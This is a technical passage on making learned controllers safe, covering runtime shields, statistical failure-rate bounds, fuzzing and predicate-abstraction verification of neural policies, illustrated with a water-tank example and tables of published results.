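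Now suppose the controller has a rain sensor that it reads before acting. The condition becomes ∀w ∃a. At level 1 the controller pumps if it is dry and stops if it rains, which leads to level 2 or 1. At level 2 it leaves the pump off. Neither level is eliminated, so a shield can now enforce a requirement that was impossible without the sensor. Published games differ in the order of moves. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the environment supplies an observation before the system acts, while Könighofer and colleagues let the agent move first. An encoding has to match the information the real controller has when it chooses an action.

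If no winning region exists, Könighofer and colleagues suggest weakening the safety requirement. Even with a good shield, an event outside the model can push the system out of the region, so the designer also needs a fallback action such as braking or landing. The tank's two shield clauses happen to provide one by keeping the pump off at level 3. The tank may then drain in dry weather, but it isn't guaranteed to.

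### Before or after the controller chooses

A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the controller chose and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both can be computed from the same winning region. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that the least restrictive correct pre-shield allows every action that keeps the system in that region. Fixing one allowed action per state as the replacement turns this pre-shield into a post-shield.

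Post-shields are easier to add because they work with a finished controller that was not designed for them. They can complicate training, though. If the agent proposes pumping and the shield substitutes "do not pump", the reward that follows results from an action the agent did not choose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield chose. Alshiekh and colleagues also discuss punishing the rejected proposal or giving it the reward its replacement earned. With either of these two options, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

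In the experiments in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained under a pre-shield outperformed agents given a post-shield only after training. The pre-shielded agents had learned to do well within the shield's limits, while the others may have learned strategies that depended on actions the shield then blocked. Alshiekh and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the agent ranks its actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

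### Verifying a shield that already exists

When the shield σ and the controller π are both fixed, nobody is left to choose an action. The proposal p follows from the state, and the executed action a follows from the state and the proposal:

p = π(s) ∧ a = σ(s, p) ∧ s′ = f(s, a, w)

This is an ordinary transition formula, so every method for computing reachable states or finding an invariant applies to it. For the tank, the post-shield sets a to p ∧ ¬h ∧ ¬l. The formula has 38 clauses: two for the faulty policy, four for the post-shield and 32 for the dynamics. Eliminating p and a leaves the same transitions as the careful policy, so the invariant ¬h ∨ ¬l proves the shielded loop safe.

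The same check works on a learned shield if an engineer can encode it. Suppose training produced a shield that blocks pumping only at level 2. The check would show that, under this shield, the faulty policy still pumps at level 1 in the rain and overflows the tank.

Dropping the two policy clauses leaves p free to take any value, just like a disturbance. The tank can then go from level 0 to 0, 1 or 2, from level 1 to 0 or 1, and from level 2 to 1 or 2, so level 3 remains unreachable. The remaining 36 clauses therefore prove the shield safe for every controller, including a neural network too large to encode. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states the general result that any strategy running under a correct shield is safe if it starts in the winning region.

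A shield can keep one controller safe and still fail this more general check. For example, a shield that blocks pumping only at level 1 makes the faulty policy safe, because that policy never pumps at level 2. With p free, the check also covers pumping at level 2 and finds an overflow. The engineer then has to either encode the controller or use a stricter shield. A shield can also pass the check and still be useless, for example by blocking all pumping so that the tank stays empty.

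### A verified program that overrides a network

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, protected neural networks with hundreds of neurons by training a simple program to imitate each network and proving the program safe. The method neither encodes the network nor uses Boolean quantifier elimination. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program computes the control action as −12.05η − 5.87ω. To prove a program safe, a constraint solver looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, is at most zero in every initial state, and never increases when the program takes a step. The states with E ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. If the solver fails, the method tries a smaller set of initial states, and may end up with several programs that each cover part of the space.

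While the system runs, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which is proven to keep the system in the invariant.

The researchers ran 15 benchmarks for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks alone had failures in eight of them, and the shields prevented them all. Five of the eight show the range:

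| Benchmark | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network / program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 / 9.8 |
| Cart and pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 / 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 / 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 / 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 / 1,135 |

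The network is worth keeping because the program alone, though safe, takes longer to bring the system to a steady state, as the last column shows. The shield rarely intervened in most benchmarks. It intervened many more times on the oscillator, and about a quarter of those interventions did not prevent an unsafe decision. The proofs depend on a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and assumes a constant rate of change within each step. Zhu and colleagues note that this can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear systems.

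The choice of invariant determines how much freedom the network has. Suppose the backup program for the water tank never pumps. Level 0 alone is then an inductive invariant, but a shield based on it would reject all pumping. Adding level 1 doesn't help, because pumping at level 0 can lead to level 2. Only the invariant with levels 0, 1 and 2 lets the controller pump at level 0. All three prove the same safety property, so a solver that stops at the first invariant it finds may produce a needlessly strict shield.

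Zhu and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing the degree of the polynomial. On the pendulum, raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions from 40,542 to 30,787 and barely changed the running time. On the self-driving car, the same change cut interventions only from 128,851 to 123,671, while the extra running time rose from 7 to 27 per cent. With degree 2, the solver found no adequate invariant for either system within two hours.

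The proof does not involve the network, so it also remains valid after retraining. A change in the environment requires a new shield, but in four tests producing one took between 4 and 10 minutes, while training one of the networks took at least 25 minutes.

The method still needs equations for the environment. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, learn them from data. Their program fits formulas to recorded steps and adds an error band wide enough to cover all of them. It then verifies a simple stand-in for the network against this model and uses the verified stand-in as a shield while the network explores. They report far fewer safety violations during training than with earlier methods. Because the error band is based only on recorded steps, a real step can still fall outside it and cause a failure.

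### Switching the shield on only where it is needed

A shield that runs before every action can slow a controller down badly. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and kept the best five for each. On the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a formal verifier found unsafe inputs for every one. A shield removed the collisions that appeared in further runs. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as long. (The shield had 1,000 logical formulas to handle, and a smaller set would have slowed the agents less.)

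The researchers avoid running the shield everywhere by identifying in advance where the network is safe without it. A sampling program divides the input space into regions and marks those in which it finds no unsafe decision. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, then tries to prove each marked region safe. The shield stays off in the proved regions and runs everywhere else. For the faulty tank policy, it would run only at level 1. Since the unsafe part of Particle World consisted of about 60,000 small regions, the researchers merged these into larger ones to make the lookup faster. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, where running the shield takes extra time but does not reduce safety.

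| Task | Time factor, shield always on | Time factor, shield on where needed | Share of steps with shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 | 13–22 | 29–45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 | 1.5–3.6 | 1–62% |

Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network in Particle World. The researchers skipped it for Mapless Navigation to save time, so the results in the lower row have only the sampling program's probabilistic guarantee.

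This approach loses the main benefit of leaving the network out of the proof, because the safe regions belong to one network and must be verified again after retraining. Marabou also checks only single decisions. If the requirement were "never pump at level 2", which the faulty tank policy satisfies, the shield would stay off at level 1. The shield's own clauses would be a suitable requirement, because they come from the winning region.

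### Accepting a small risk

A safety game ignores how likely each event is, so its shield can forbid actions that are almost always harmless. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had a 5 per cent chance of being pushed off course by wind at each step. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly all the way around a building. Shields that allowed a collision risk of 3 or 5 per cent over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. With these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or with none.

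These probabilistic shields allow an action if the controller could still keep the total risk within the limit by acting safely afterwards, but they don't force it to do so. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.1 and the limit is 0.1 over four steps. The shield allows the action at the first step because safe actions could follow, and allows it at each later step for the same reason. A controller that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

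*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) closes this gap by computing the failure probability of the worst policy that a shield allows. It builds the shield gradually, permitting another choice only if the enlarged shield still meets the limit. The drawbacks are that whether the shield allows an action can depend on what else it already allows, and that the procedure may approach the most permissive result without reaching it in finitely many steps.

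### Size and scale

According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can compute shields for environments with billions of states, or a little over 30 bits. Real applications may need far more. One way to save bits is to omit everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this reduction into its workflow and can then replace probabilities with an adversary for a worst-case guarantee. For systems in which the controller sees only some of the state, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) instead splits the model into parts and computes their shields in parallel.

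The finished shield also has to fit on the device that runs it. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, divide a continuous state space into a grid, solve the safety game on its cells, and then merge neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger boxes:

| Model | Cells | Boxes after merging | Synthesis time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 |
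| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 |

The choice of variables can matter more than the merging. Describing the ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity required only 1,300 cells. Synthesis then took five seconds, and merging left 79 boxes. Shields of this size are easy to encode, since each box needs at most one clause per forbidden action.

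Uppaal Coshy finds the moves between cells by simulating from sample points, so it can miss a move and allow an unsafe action. The researchers therefore tested each shield in 10,000 runs. They saw no failures, which supports a safety probability of at least 99.47 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. To prove a shield safe, an engineer could encode its merged boxes, bound the dynamics from above and below, and verify the finished shield for every action the controller might propose.

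## Checking by sampling: how many runs, and what they prove

Sampling requires only a simulator that runs the closed loop, with no clauses or invariant. Before the first run, the tester must choose the distribution of initial states and disturbances, the horizon (the number of steps in a run), the event that counts as a failure, and the stopping rule. The tester then simulates independently drawn runs, counts the failures, and reports an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence.

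These choices determine what the number means. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure for a two-legged robot if it falls within 300 steps, and for a simulated car if it collides or doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps. Standing still therefore counts as a pass for the robot but a failure for the car. The random seed matters too, since 30,000 runs that each start from the same seed just repeat one run.

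Checking single decisions, whether by testing or by proof, is a poor guide to how a controller performs over a whole run. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a policy for crossing a frozen lake with holes in it. The policy copies an expert in every state except one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but it does badly when run.

### When every run is clean

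Suppose each run fails with probability p. Then N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The tester picks α, the acceptable risk of reporting a false bound, and solves for the p at which a clean sample would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)ᴺ = α,  so  p = 1 − α^(1/N)

If the true failure probability were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs would be less than α. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is very close to −3, so the bound is about 3/N.

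A similar calculation works when some runs fail. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the general form: the bound is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures still have probability α. At 95 per cent confidence it works out as follows:

| Failures seen | Upper bound | Runs to support "below 1 in 10,000" | Runs to support "below 1 in a million" |
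|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 105,000 | 10.5 million |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent only increases the number of clean runs needed from 30,000 to about 46,000, whereas showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower always takes ten times as many runs.

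The formula does not include the size of the network or the number of states, so a policy with a million weights needs the same 30,000 runs as the tank's two-clause policy. Each run may take longer, though. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) reports that one call to a small network took 1 to 4 milliseconds. At that speed, the network calls for 30,000 runs of 100 steps take between 50 minutes and three and a half hours on one processor, and those for 3 million runs take between three days and two weeks.

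### Intervals for a failure rate

The Clopper–Pearson interval bounds the failure probability from both sides. If k of N runs fail and the confidence is 1 − δ, the interval is

[B(δ/2; k, N − k + 1), B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, N − k)]

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. The upper end is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ/2, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would. (With no failures the lower end is 0.) Because the interval divides the risk of error between its two ends, a clean sample gives an upper end of about 3.7/N instead of 3/N. Kang and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 1.1 per cent for one of their policies from 1,000 random runs. That corresponds to 11 failures, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.96 per cent.

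Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs in advance. To estimate a probability to within ε either way, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445 runs for ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) that Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, and Hoeffding always needs more runs in the comparisons in *What Are the Odds?* (2024). The difference is much larger for rare failures. Hoeffding needs 184 million runs to reach a precision of 0.0001, about 6,000 times the number of failure-free runs that support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, because its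 formula has to allow for a true probability near one half, where results vary most.

The interval in most textbooks, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works very badly when no run fails. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval puts the failure probability at exactly 0, whether there were ten runs or ten million. Budde and colleagues class the interval as unsound, meaning that it can miss the true value more often than its stated confidence allows. In one of their examples, a rare event with a large reward determines an average, and most samples of 500 runs do not contain the event. Intervals with a stated confidence of 95 per cent contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time.

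Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of tools for estimating probabilities. Five of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs used a provably sound method by default, but only two of the ten that work towards a chosen precision did. Users should therefore check which kind of confidence interval a tool computes before relying on its stated 95 per cent confidence.

### Stopping early

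Checking the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks good enough breaks the guarantee, because a lucky streak is more likely to end the test than an unlucky one. Suppose a tester plans 30,000 runs but extends the test to 47,000 if one fails, because the table allows one failure in that many runs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the tester has a 7.6 per cent chance of wrongly claiming a lower one, instead of 5 per cent. Being willing to extend the test again after a second failure would raise that chance further.

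The sequential probability ratio test lets the tester decide after every run whether to stop. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate p₀ and an unacceptable rate p₁, and tracks how much likelier the results so far are under p₁ than under p₀. Each failure multiplies this ratio by p₁/p₀, and each clean run multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is slightly below 1. For error risks of about 5 per cent, the tester accepts the controller when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19.

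If p₀ is 1 in 20,000 and p₁ is 1 in 5,000, the test accepts after about 19,600 runs without a failure. Each failure quadruples the likelihood ratio, which postpones acceptance by about 9,200 runs, and three failures within the first 8,000 runs lead to rejection. If the true failure rate lies between p₀ and p₁, the test may accept or reject. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound if the user accepts the gap between p₀ and p₁ as its margin of error.

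### A thousand clean runs of a faulty tank

Suppose it rains with probability 0.00001 in each step, independently, and a run of the faulty tank lasts 100 steps. In dry weather the tank is at level 1 before every even-numbered step, and rain in any of those 50 steps causes an overflow. Rain in an odd-numbered step does no harm by itself, and two wet steps in one run are too rare to matter. The probability of failure per run is therefore

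1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0005

A tester who makes 1,000 runs sees no failure with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. In that case the tester would report a failure rate below 0.003 at 95 per cent confidence, which is correct, since the true rate is a sixth of that bound. But the tester would report the same bound for the careful policy, although explicit enumeration separates the two policies after a few single steps. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one overflow, the tester needs about 6,000 runs.

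The bound also holds only if the weather behaves as it did in the simulator. Random runs, however many, cannot limit what an adversary can do. Even without an adversary, raising the probability of rain from 0.00001 to 0.001 raises the failure rate from 0.05 per cent to almost 5 per cent. Gros and colleagues tested a similar change on a neural policy that drives a vehicle around a track. During training, each attempt to change speed failed with probability 20 per cent. When they raised this to 50 per cent, the policy's chance of reaching the goal matched the best achievable only near the goal line.

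A longer horizon can turn a small risk into a near certainty. The faulty tank fails with probability 0.5 per cent over 1,000 steps, and above 99 per cent over a million steps, which take just under two years at one step per minute. The tester can extrapolate only because the risk per step is known to stay constant. If a sensor drifted out of range after 101 steps, a tester who ran only 100 steps at a time would miss it.

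Choosing runs after seeing the results invalidates the bound. If a controller fails once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 30,000 runs has no failures 5 per cent of the time. A tester who starts again after every batch with a failure has a 64 per cent chance of getting a batch without one within twenty attempts. The same thing happens, less obviously, when a developer trains twenty policies, tests each with 30,000 runs and publishes the record of one that never failed. A valid bound for the chosen policy requires a fresh set of runs.

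### Changing the odds and correcting for it

Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons among the open problems in verifying learned policies. Importance sampling is one way to see more failures. It draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failure more likely, then weights each run to correct for the change. The weight is the probability of the run's disturbances under the real distribution divided by their probability under the altered one.

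In the tank, the tester could raise the chance of rain to 0.01 per step. About 39 per cent of runs of the faulty policy then overflow. A run that overflows after one dry step and one wet step has the weight

(0.99999 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

and a clean run counts as 0. The average over all runs estimates the true failure probability, 0.0005. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 5 per cent of that value, whereas ordinary sampling would need some 800,000 runs to do as well.

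A good estimate is not yet a guarantee. Weighted runs no longer count as plain successes and failures, so binomial bounds such as Clopper–Pearson do not apply. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. If Z is the average weighted result, V its sample variance and W the largest possible weight, then with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

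To keep W small, they draw only a fraction a of the samples from the region where failures seem likely and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 2 for an even split. They tested the bound on a car braking behind another. The starting states were supposedly safe for a car braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². The gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling.

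The last term can still make the bound too loose when failures are very rare. In the tank example, a completely dry run has the largest weight, about 2.7. With 1,000 runs, the last term alone is then more than 0.023, so the bound is far worse than the 0.003 that 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure would support. If the tester can prove that the tank never overflows without rain, only the weights of runs with rain matter. The largest of these is 0.0027, which lowers the bound to about 0.0006. A tester with a black-box simulator has no such proof.

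Importance splitting copies the runs that get closest to failure, without changing the disturbances. Suppose a run must pass three stages to fail and has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each, so that one run in a million fails. Of 1,000 runs, about ten pass the first stage. The program starts 1,000 new runs from the states those ten reached, does the same after the second stage, and multiplies the fractions that passed each stage. About 3,000 partial runs can estimate a probability that ordinary sampling would need millions of runs to measure.

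But copies of the same run are not independent, so a binomial interval does not apply to them either. To get a confidence bound, the tester has to repeat the whole procedure independently and use an interval that is sound for the repeated estimates. Splitting would also not help with the tank, because almost every run reaches level 1 immediately and the single wet step that remains has no stages to split.

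### Searching for a failure

A falsifier can choose its tests freely, because it does not have to measure how often failures happen. Guided falsification uses an optimiser or a learned model to pick initial states and disturbances that bring the system closer to failure. Policy fuzzing makes many small changes to earlier tests and keeps the promising ones. Any failure these methods find is a real failure of the simulated loop if the test starts from a permitted state and uses permitted disturbances. Finding no failures does not put a bound on the failure rate, because the tests are not a random sample.

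Some methods can both find a failure and estimate how common failures are. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* describes one for single decisions of a network. It estimates the proportion of inputs that violate a property, and any violating input it finds proves that the network can violate that property.

Kang and colleagues compared five policy fuzzers with random testing on three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, walking on two legs, and driving in a simulated city. MDPFuzz, which relies on running many tests quickly, found the most failures. SeqDivFuzz, which abandons tests that resemble earlier ones, found more varied failures. Random testing, which earlier studies had often left out of their comparisons, did better than many of the fuzzers, particularly on simple tasks. Guiding the search mattered more in the complex environments.

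A fuzzer can also produce tests that no policy could pass, such as a car that starts in an impossible position. Kang and colleagues therefore count a failure only if a separately trained policy passes the same test. This excludes impossible tests, but it also discards solvable tests that both policies fail. They set aside 1,000 random tests to measure whether policies improve after retraining on the failures. Using the fuzzer to find failures and random tests to measure improvement seems right, because the fuzzer's failure count depends on how hard it searched, while the random tests still estimate a failure rate.

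### Neural policies inside a formal model

Statistical model checking applies these bounds to random runs of a formal probabilistic model. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) extended it to neural policies. The model describes the possible actions and the probability of each result but leaves the choice of action open. At every step, the checker passes the current state to the network and carries out the action the network returns. This leaves only the random events undetermined, so the checker can sample runs as usual. If the network outputs an action that the model does not allow in that state, the run moves to a "stalled" state, which makes the error visible.

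The checker doesn't analyse the network's weights, so the method works for any kind of policy. But *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that it still requires a formal, executable model of the task. In that respect, it takes as much preparation as a proof.

Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, in which a vehicle has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They estimated the probability of a crash or of success from every cell of the map, to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence. On the smallest map, the best policy's crash probability was below 0.1 from most cells, but on the two larger maps it exceeded 0.5 over sizeable areas. The estimates also revealed faults that the training scores did not show. On one track, a further 20,000 training episodes raised the average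 score, but from one area near the start the resulting policy reached the goal less than a quarter of the time.

They then enlarged one of the tracks until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly changed, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, because the vehicle needed more steps to reach the goal. Policies of medium quality needed the most runs, since their results varied more than those of very good or very bad policies.

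A precision of 0.01 is enough to expose a policy that crashes half the time, but not to support a claim that a policy crashes only once in 10,000 runs. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each cell separately, so on the original large map, which has 30 × 33 cells, dozens of estimates could be off by more than 0.01. To cover all 990 cells at once, a tester can divide the 5 per cent risk among them, which raises Hoeffding's number from 18,445 to about 53,000 runs per cell. The stopping rule is a smaller concern, because Gros and colleagues probably used an adaptive method that performed correctly in tests but lacks a full proof. Budde and colleagues list that method as the tool's earlier default for a chosen precision.

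### A bound without a number of runs

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines recorded data, model checking and falsification. One program groups the states in recorded runs into clusters and builds a graph of the moves between them. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, searches this graph for unsafe paths. A second program then searches for failures missing from the graph, starting from states with a high estimated risk and moving towards states unlike the recorded ones.

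Le and colleagues claim a guarantee that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a term for bounds that hold up to a stated error with a stated confidence. According to their theorem, the method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster that the graph marks as high-risk.
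- The learned estimate of risk is accurate to within a fixed error for every state and action.
- The measure of unfamiliarity fails to flag an unfamiliar state and action with probability at most δ.

The δ in the conclusion is the δ of the third assumption, and the number of runs appears nowhere. The proof is a sketch that takes for granted that the search will reach any unsafe run starting in an unfamiliar region, although the experiments allowed only 100 episodes. The first assumption is also hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that the graph may omit critical transitions. In the insulin-dosing task, the graph preserved the policy's action in only 37 per cent of its clusters.

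The experiments show why the search is necessary. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in a maze and 86 in a second navigation task. With a shield switched on, Storm found none in either task, but the search still found 63 and 57. These counts are not failure rates, because the program records a violation whenever the learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold. It may also alter the state during a run, so the real loop may never enter some of the recorded states. A hundred episodes from the ordinary distribution without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 per cent, but that bound would not depend on any of the three assumptions.

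## What happened when the same controllers were sampled and verified

Two lines of research have simulated learned controllers and formally verified the same controllers. The studies of planning policies use predicate abstraction, which sorts states into groups and relies on an SMT solver. The ReachECO study of continuous controllers uses reachability analysis with boxes. Neither method eliminates quantifiers from CNF formulas, but both, like repeated elimination, compute a set that contains every reachable state. Their results are therefore probably the best available guide to how proof and sampling compare on learned controllers.

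### Grouping states by predicates

A predicate is a condition on the state, such as "the level is 3" or x ≤ y. Predicate abstraction groups together states that give all the chosen predicates the same truth values, then works out which groups the system can move between. The groups play the same role as cells, but their borders can follow any linear condition. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapted the method to learned policies by counting a move only if the policy would choose the action that causes it.

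In the water tank, the single predicate "the level is 3" splits the levels into two groups, 0 to 2 and 3. The solver then checks whether the careful policy's action can lead to level 3 from any lower level in any weather. It cannot, so this one query proves the policy safe. An abstraction that allowed every action would wrongly report a possible overflow, because pumping at level 2 causes one.

With predicates P₁ to Pₙ, let the bits b₁ to bₙ be their truth values before a step and b′₁ to b′ₙ their values afterwards. A move between two groups is possible if

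∃s ∃a ∃s′ [b₁ = P₁(s) ∧ … ∧ bₙ = Pₙ(s) ∧ a = π(s) ∧ Move(s, a, s′) ∧ b′₁ = P₁(s′) ∧ … ∧ b′ₙ = Pₙ(s′)]

where Move(s, a, s′) is true if action a can take the system from s to s′ under some disturbance. The states and the action are under the quantifier, and only the truth values of the predicates stay free. This is an existential projection, just like an image, except that it projects onto the predicates instead of the bits of the next state. Full elimination would produce one Boolean formula for all the moves. Vinzent and colleagues instead fix the truth values and ask the solver about one move at a time, much as the enumeration methods do for images.

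With n predicates, up to 2ⁿ groups could follow each group. To avoid trying them all, the program chooses the new truth values one predicate at a time and skips combinations that earlier choices rule out. For example, if "the level is at least 3" is true, "the level is at least 2" must also be true. For neural policies, checking the condition a = π(s) takes most of the time. The program first passes each query to Marabou, the neural network verifier, which treats whole-number variables as real numbers. If the query has no real solution, it has no whole-number solution either. If Marabou returns a fraction such as 2.5, the program splits the query into "at most 2" and "at least 3" and tries again.

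If no chain of moves leads from an initial group to one containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe. If there is such a chain, it may be a false alarm. For example, with the faulty tank policy and the same two groups, the solver finds a move from the lower group to level 3, starting from level 1 in the rain. But the tank starts at level 0 and can't reach level 3 from there in one step. A program can work backwards from the overflow to derive that a pumping tank in the rain overflows only from level 1 upwards, and so add the predicate "the level is at least 1". The groups are now level 0, levels 1 and 2, and level 3. The shortest chain through them corresponds to a dry step followed by a wet one, which is the real failure. This cycle of checking an alarm and adding predicates is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

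Some false alarms come from the policy rather than the dynamics. Suppose a robot starts 4 metres from a wall and moves 2 metres at a time. Its policy drives forward at distance 4 and turns away for good at 3 or 2, but it has learned to drive forward at 1. If the predicates group distances 1 and 2 together, the solver reports a possible collision from distance 1. The robot never reaches that distance, because it moves from 4 to 2 and then turns away. Driving forward would hit the wall from either 1 or 2, so only the policy's action makes 2 safe. Adding the predicate "the distance is at most 1" separates the two states and removes the alarm.

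Vinzent, Wu and colleagues describe this kind of split in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023). The method may need more than one split, but always a finite number, so with enough time and memory it ends with either a proof or a real failure. They also tried to choose better predicates by working out which variables influence the policy's decision near the split. This sometimes saved time, but no version was clearly the best.

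### Teachers that simulation had already refuted

Putrich and colleagues give the most direct comparison. They took 26 planning tasks from *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (2025), by Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues. The tasks include stacking blocks, driving a truck along an icy road and storing aircraft parts for Airbus. Each task has a neural policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that served as the teacher. They trained formula networks, whose neurons are ANDs and ORs, as students to imitate it. "Classification" students learned to copy the teacher's action, and "regression" students learned to copy the score it gives every action. They then ran policy predicate abstraction on each policy for up to 24 hours.

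| Policies | Literals per rule | Safe | Unsafe | Timed out | Runs reaching goal | Runs failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | – | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% | 6% |
| Classification, one-hot inputs | 47 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 81% | 6% |
| Classification, model's conditions | 6 | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% | 5% |
| Regression, one-hot inputs | 65 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 52% | 18% |
| Regression, model's conditions | 8 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% | 12% |

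The verifier finished on 5 teachers, compared with 12 classification students and 16 regression students. In the best case, verification time fell from 22,528 seconds (over six hours) for the teacher to 43 seconds for the student. In the next best, it fell from 1,523 seconds to 35. In both cases the student was a regression student, and the verifier proved it safe.

When the inputs were conditions from the task's own model instead of one-hot inputs, 5 fewer classification students and 11 fewer regression students timed out. The rules were also shorter, by a factor of about eight according to the averages in the table, although Putrich and colleagues give a factor of about five.

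The comparison with the teachers somewhat favors the students. For each task and row, the table counts the best verdict among six candidate students (three sizes, each with two learning rates), while the teacher had only one attempt. This seems unlikely to explain a drop from six hours to 43 seconds, but it may explain some of the extra verdicts. A proof about a student also does not apply to its teacher, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the student.

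Most of the verdicts on students were "unsafe", and their teachers were usually unsafe too. Sampling found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 teachers on which the verifier timed out. Combining the verdicts with the failure rates that the study reports for each teacher gives the full picture:

| Teacher's record in simulation | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure (7 teachers) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
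| At least one failure (19 teachers) | 0 | 1 | 18 |

Simulation had already shown that the 19 teachers in the lower row could fail. The verifier ran for 24 hours on each of 18 of them without reaching an answer, a total of 18 days of computing. Eleven of the 19 failed in about 1 per cent of runs or more, and at a 1 per cent failure rate, 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. An engineer should therefore simulate first and use the verifier only on policies that show no failures.

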